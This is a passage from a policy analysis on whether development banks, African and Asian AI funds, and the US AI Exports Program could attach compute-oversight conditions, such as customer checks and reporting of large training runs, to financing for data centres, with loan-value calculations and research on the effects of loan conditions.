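IFC is usually a minority lender. In December 2024 it put $100 million into a financing round of more than $900 million for Yondr's data centre campus in Malaysia, according to The Star's *IFC, consortium commit over US$900mil in financing to data centre in Malaysia* (2024). The other lenders included HSBC, ING and Natixis. IFC had earlier made a $50 million bridge loan, which it says helped attract these lenders. The World Bank says that commercial lenders were not offering finance at that stage. A participation condition would have had the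 most force then, when the developer had few alternatives. Another company, Vantage, has since bought the campus, so the condition would also have had to bind the next owner.

IFC's public conditions are mostly environmental and social. The Johor campus must meet IFC's green building standard. Manila Bulletin (2026) reports that IFC reviewed environmental and social risks in the Philippines in 2025 and 2026. IFC staff also visited the sites, including one for a data centre built for a single tenant. They could have asked then who the tenant was and whether it planned to train large models. IFC may have asked for customer checks in its loan contracts, which are confidential.

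The World Bank's lending to governments supports reforms in data protection, cybersecurity, competition and simpler permits. Romania, for example, is moving up to 60 government applications to the cloud under a new regulatory framework. The bank's advice on AI rules is also non-binding. In *Global Trends in AI Governance*, Appaya and Ng (2024) set out four approaches for governments: industry self-governance, soft law, binding law and supervised trials. They call international cooperation essential for harmonising standards, which supports the case for a common threshold. But they warn against a single approach for all countries, and a standard loan condition would come close to that.

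### Shared compute and the African funds

The World Bank's newest programme would suit compute oversight better than the Bank's loans do. The Bank announced the AI Infrastructure and Readiness Initiative in Seoul in October 2026. It will give governments shared access to AI chips and charge them for what they use. According to WAM's *World Bank Group launches first Digital Strategy to expand access, create Jobs* (2026), the initiative will start in Africa and Latin America and offer an alternative to national data centres. Neither that report nor Down To Earth's *World Bank launches first digital strategy to expand internet access* (2026) gives a budget.

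The operator of a shared pool of chips has to know who is using them to bill for that use, so a customer check would require little extra. However, the bank wants to support what it calls small AI, such as tools that recognise crop diseases, which uses far less compute than any legal threshold. The initiative could help governments gain experience with customer checks and usage records, but it would probably never involve a training run that an overseer needed to know about.

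The World Bank is also extending a regional programme in West Africa, through which Mauritania will receive more money for AI infrastructure and skills (Whitehead, 2026, *Mauritania and World Bank Expand WARDIP Programme to Include AI Infrastructure*). Because the programme already covers several countries, it would be a convenient way to introduce common rules, though none of its members hosts a large AI cluster yet.

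The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. It aims to coordinate $1 billion a year for a decade, starting in five countries and reaching 20 by the end of 2027, as *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery* explains. In each country the partners will work in three stages:

1. They study where AI could raise productivity.
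2. They prepare public and private projects until investors can finance them.
3. They bring governments, investors and regional bodies together on an investment platform.

The first stage would be the natural time to ask whether a country has, or expects to have, a data centre large enough for compute oversight to apply. But the partners describe the foundations of AI as energy, data and skills, and measure success mainly by productivity. They have not announced any condition about training runs.

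At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed an Africa AI Fund that would draw $60 billion from public, private and philanthropic sources, six times the African Development Bank's plan. The proposal did not make compute oversight a condition either. The African Union is also working on ways for countries to finance regional data centres together. Ekonomist's *Yapay zekanın güç deposu veri merkezleri* reports that the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* gives this as an example of how smaller economies could cut costs. Countries that co-own a data centre could add customer checks to its rules without outsiders imposing them.

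The Asian Development Bank's largest relevant pledge is the $5 billion for ASEAN's digital agreement, some of which could pay for a customer check based on digital identities. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which China founded, approved $150 million in 2021 for data centres in Asia through a fund managed by the Singaporean company Keppel. The AIIB's environmental and social policy applies to such investments, but has no rule on what the data centres' customers compute. Because the money goes through a fund, the bank would also have to rely on Keppel to pass any condition on to each site.

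### What a cheaper loan is worth

Suppose a development bank lends a company $100 million for 15 years to build a data centre. The company pays interest every year and repays the loan at the end. If the rate is 2 percentage points below the market rate, the company saves $2 million a year. A dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so the savings have to be discounted. At 8% a year, their value today is

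$2 million × (1 − 1.08^−15) / 0.08 ≈ $17.1 million.

This is the most the company would give up for the loan if it cares only about the price. If a rival lender offers a rate 1 point below the market with no conditions, the company can save about $8.6 million in today's money by borrowing there instead. Only the other $8.6 million is then an inducement to accept the conditions, and complying with them at $500,000 a year would use up half of it. At $1 million a year, the company would be no better off with the conditional loan than with the rival's.

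A discount on a real loan is often worth less than this, because companies repay gradually. India's state infrastructure bank, NaBFID, has approved loans of more than $313 million each for at least four data centres, according to Das and Patil (2026), in *Nabfid sanctions over ₹3,000 crore loans for data centres amid AI push*. The borrowers may wait up to five years to start repaying and then have ten years to finish. With equal yearly repayments on that schedule, a 2-point discount on $100 million is worth about $13.6 million. NaBFID is also an example of a rival lender, and its four loans total more than $1.25 billion, more than all the IFC deals in the table.

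A company could also refinance the original loan after five years, when it would have saved $8 million in today's money, and no longer be bound by the clause. The bank could prevent this by requiring the company to keep reporting for all 15 years, or to pay back the discount if it ended the loan early.

These sums could cover paperwork but not the loss of a large customer. If the 14,000 chips at the 20-megawatt site rent for $2 an hour each, they bring in about $670,000 a day when fully booked, so the whole $17.1 million equals less than four weeks' rent. An owner would probably accept a duty to report a customer, but would need much more money to turn one away.

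IFC generally tries not to undercut commercial lenders, so a 2-point discount would normally require subsidised money from donors. Combining donor money with IFC's own is called blended finance, and IFC has used it for Raxio. Without a subsidy, IFC can offer a loan that others will not make yet, as it did in Johor. That can be worth more to a developer than a low rate, but only until other lenders are willing to lend.

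### Whether conditions change policy

Economists have studied conditions on loans to governments much more than clauses in loans to companies. Their results are discouraging for a bank that wants to change a reluctant government's mind. In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson examined 220 reform programmes backed by World Bank loans. Domestic politics, including whether voters had elected the government and how long it had been in power, correctly predicted the outcome about three-quarters of the time. The number of conditions and the amount of bank staff time made no measurable difference after adjustment for other factors.

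That evidence suggests a loan would have more effect in Malaysia, which already plans a data-centre law, than in a country whose government sees loose rules as a way to attract business. The bank could pay for engineers and a secure reporting system, and ask ministers to include a training threshold in the bill while they are still drafting it.

Reforms made for a loan may not last. In *International Demands for Austerity* (2019), Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway studied IMF loans that required public sector changes. Governments cut their wage bills in the short term, which shows that conditions can affect policy, but the cuts did not last once domestic pressure built up. The economist Paul Collier recounted a more extreme case, in which Kenya's government took World Bank money for the same agricultural reform four times in 15 years and reversed it each time.

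A rule that affects a few large data centres would meet less public opposition than spending cuts, which hurt voters. But it would also have few defenders, so a government could keep a reporting law while leaving the regulator without staff, and hardly anyone would notice.

There is better evidence for eligibility rules. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US agency founded in 2004, gives grants to poor countries that do well on published measures such as control of corruption and spending on health. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc, in *Can Foreign Aid Create an Incentive for Good Governance?* (2006), found that potential recipients improved on 25% more of the measures after the agency's creation than before it, allowing for general trends, but they did not consider this conclusive. The grants were also often worth hundreds of millions of dollars, many times the value of the discount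 in the loan example.

Even losing a large amount of money may not persuade a government to give up a law it cares about. In August 2023 the World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda's government over a harsh law against homosexuality. Uganda kept the law, and in June 2025 the bank said it would lend again, with measures to prevent discrimination in its own projects. Few governments would resist a duty to report training runs as strongly, unless they suspected the reports would help a foreign power.

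### When a borrower has another lender

China is a real counterpart to the rival in the loan example, since its loans usually come with few policy conditions. Hernandez (2017), in *Are “New” Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 to test how the World Bank responds to such competition. The World Bank attached 15% fewer conditions to its loans (for example, 17 instead of 20) for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid.

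Hernandez found that competition from new lenders affected the World Bank's conditions more than concern about borrowers' debt did. That concern might have led the Bank to demand more reforms, as Maroof (2020) explains in *Assessing the Impact of China’s Aid on the World Bank Conditionality*. In a 2015 version of the study, Hernandez added that aid from traditional donors rarely changed the Bank's terms, and made them stricter when it did. Better-off borrowers that received money from Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates tended to face fewer World Bank conditions, but only until about 2000.

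Later researchers disagree about whether China affects how the World Bank gives aid. Maroof distinguished between conditions that a government must legally meet to receive money and looser targets for a project's progress, and concluded that China is challenging the way the World Bank gives aid in Africa. Clarke and Dolan (2020) found that Chinese aid had no effect on how strict the World Bank's conditions were. None of these researchers could assign Chinese aid at random, so its effect is hard to isolate. A government that dislikes conditions may both seek Chinese aid and bargain harder with the World Bank. Counting conditions also treats trivial and difficult ones the same.

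Even if Hernandez is right, the World Bank still attached most of its usual conditions. But a condition on compute oversight would be new and have few defenders inside the bank, so it would be one of the easiest to drop. China also makes AI chips and runs data centres abroad, so it could offer a borrower the whole project as well as the loan.

### Charters and votes

The World Bank's charter forbids it to interfere in a member's politics and says that "only economic considerations shall be relevant" to its decisions. The African and Asian Development Banks and the AIIB have similar rules. A condition meant to keep advanced AI under American control would clearly break them. A condition meant to prevent a catastrophe is harder to classify, because its purpose is safety but the catastrophe would also destroy a great deal of wealth.

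The banks have broadened what they count as economic before. World Bank staff long avoided corruption as a political subject, until the bank's president, James Wolfensohn, began to treat it as an obstacle to development in 1996. Checking a data centre's customers already has a simple economic justification, because a site that unknowingly serves a blacklisted company may lose its chip supply and then be unable to repay its loan. Malaysian lenders worried about this in November 2026. A duty to report what a lawful customer trains is harder to justify, since an unreported training run doesn't make the loan riskier.

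Governments would also have to vote for the policy. The US has about 16% of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm, about 13% in the Asian Development Bank and about 6% in the African Development Bank. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the US cannot formally block a new safeguard alone. But boards prefer consensus, and they would be reluctant to overrule the largest shareholder on AI. The World Bank's president was not invited to the Miami summit, but that did not change these voting shares.

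A different US government could also use American influence in favour of oversight. A 1989 US law bars American representatives at the development banks from supporting projects with serious environmental effects unless an assessment has been available for at least 120 days. Congress could use the same method to require a customer check for large data centres.

The US has no vote at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) because it is not a member. China has more than a quarter of the votes there, enough to block decisions that need a three-quarters majority. If the World Bank adopted a condition and the AIIB did not, borrowers in Asia could avoid it by borrowing from the AIIB. A common rule would therefore need the agreement of both the US and China, much as it would in the G20.

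### Private money and fairness

Private lenders can finance many of these projects without a development bank. In September 2026 Zankore, a company backed by Nvidia, secured a loan of up to $3.1 billion from Citi, ING, Natixis, QNB and UOB to install Nvidia chips in Indonesia (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Zankore raises a $3.1bn loan to buy Nvidia GPUs for Indonesia*). The loan is nearly three times the total of the IFC deals in the table.

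Ajay Banga, the World Bank's president, said in October that the availability of capital was "not really an issue" (EconoTimes, *World Bank’s Banga Sees Less AI Funding Hesitation in Emerging Markets*, 2026). He was comparing projects in emerging markets with the huge AI projects of rich countries. But poorer countries still struggle to attract lenders. The Development Committee's *Private Capital Mobilization and Jobs* (2026), a paper for the bank's member governments, estimates that institutional investors hold about $280 trillion and says that developing countries have tapped little of it. So development banks have the most leverage in places where private investors will not go, and few of those places can host a cluster of 70,000 chips.

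A small public lender can still influence large private ones. Since 2003 many commercial banks, including ING and Natixis, which lent to both Yondr and Zankore, have followed the Equator Principles, a voluntary code that applies IFC's environmental and social standards to their own project loans. If IFC added a customer check to its standards, the code could extend the check to deals that do not involve IFC. But banks are free to leave the code, as Citi and three other large American banks did in 2024.

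Fairness is another reason to limit conditions to large sites. If a condition applied to every data centre, most of the paperwork would fall to borrowers such as Raxio, whose African sites could hardly train a model that any threshold covers. Rich countries that don't borrow from these banks would face no such condition, although they host most of the world's AI compute. A bank could apply the condition only to sites with more than 14 megawatts for AI, the level suggested earlier for Malaysia. The planned sites in Johor are well above that level, and Raxio's are well below it.

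The borrower should not have to pay the full cost of compliance, since most of the benefit of oversight goes to other countries. If compliance costs $500,000 a year, the bank could cover it on a $100 million loan with a grant worth $4.3 million today. Reports could go to the borrower's own government, and the bank would only need confirmation that the company had reported.

### The American AI Exports Program

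The US government already ties finance for AI infrastructure to conditions, though for a different purpose. In 2025 President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program, which promotes complete packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. A September 2026 order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, so officials now call it the American SI Exports Program.

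The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies, led by an American one, must offer five things together: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security and applications. The main conditions are about where these come from:

- At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American.
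- American owners must normally hold at least 51% of any company that owns the models, with some flexibility for open-weight models.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the first two conditions for a leading foreign company when the package is for that company's home country. Approved groups may get diplomatic help, referrals to federal lenders and quicker review of export licences, but none of these is guaranteed. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November the department approved 33 groups under 19 lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American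 CEOs Selected* reports. A second route, for groups formed around a particular foreign deal, was due to open on 30 November.

Much of the finance would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), a government agency that helps foreigners buy American goods. EXIM (2026) launched an AI initiative in May that it said could unlock "potentially billions" in financing. The bank normally limits its support according to how much of an export is American, but for approved AI exports it also counts some foreign parts. In EXIM's example, this raises the amount it can finance by more than $80 million, or about a third. The bank has more than $100 billion of unused lending capacity, according to The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports*, though other industries can draw on that too.

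A development bank's condition would require a borrower to follow a rule on oversight. The American programme requires no new law from the buyer's government and mostly restricts who may sell. It comes closest to compute oversight when officials consider the risks of a package's end uses and end users. But applicants need not name their customers at this stage, since they may not have any yet, and the rules do not require them to disclose what anyone will train.

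The programme could work against oversight. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* says government support for the packages may include "dissuading burdensome foreign regulation". A development bank could then ask a country to adopt a reporting duty while American diplomats advise against it.

The AI Exports Program also has a problem familiar to development banks, in that it can support deals that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration must use the program for economic statecraft and not merely approve such deals. A buyer who would have bought American chips without the cheap loan has no reason to accept a condition in return for it.

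For some buyers, however, the export licence matters more than the loan. The Commerce Department announced the 33 groups on 16 November, the same day as its new export rule, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. The rule requires licences for Malaysia and the other newly listed countries. The programme offers approved sellers priority when they apply for these licences, which no development bank can offer.

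A later administration could use this combination for compute oversight without creating a new body or asking a borrower to change its laws. It could approve only packages whose cloud operator checks large customers and reports large training runs to the host government. The duty would fall on the companies in the package, so officials could enforce it by removing any that failed to comply from the programme. A buyer that objected could still turn to a Chinese supplier, which the programme is meant to prevent, so American officials would have a strong reason to keep the duty light.
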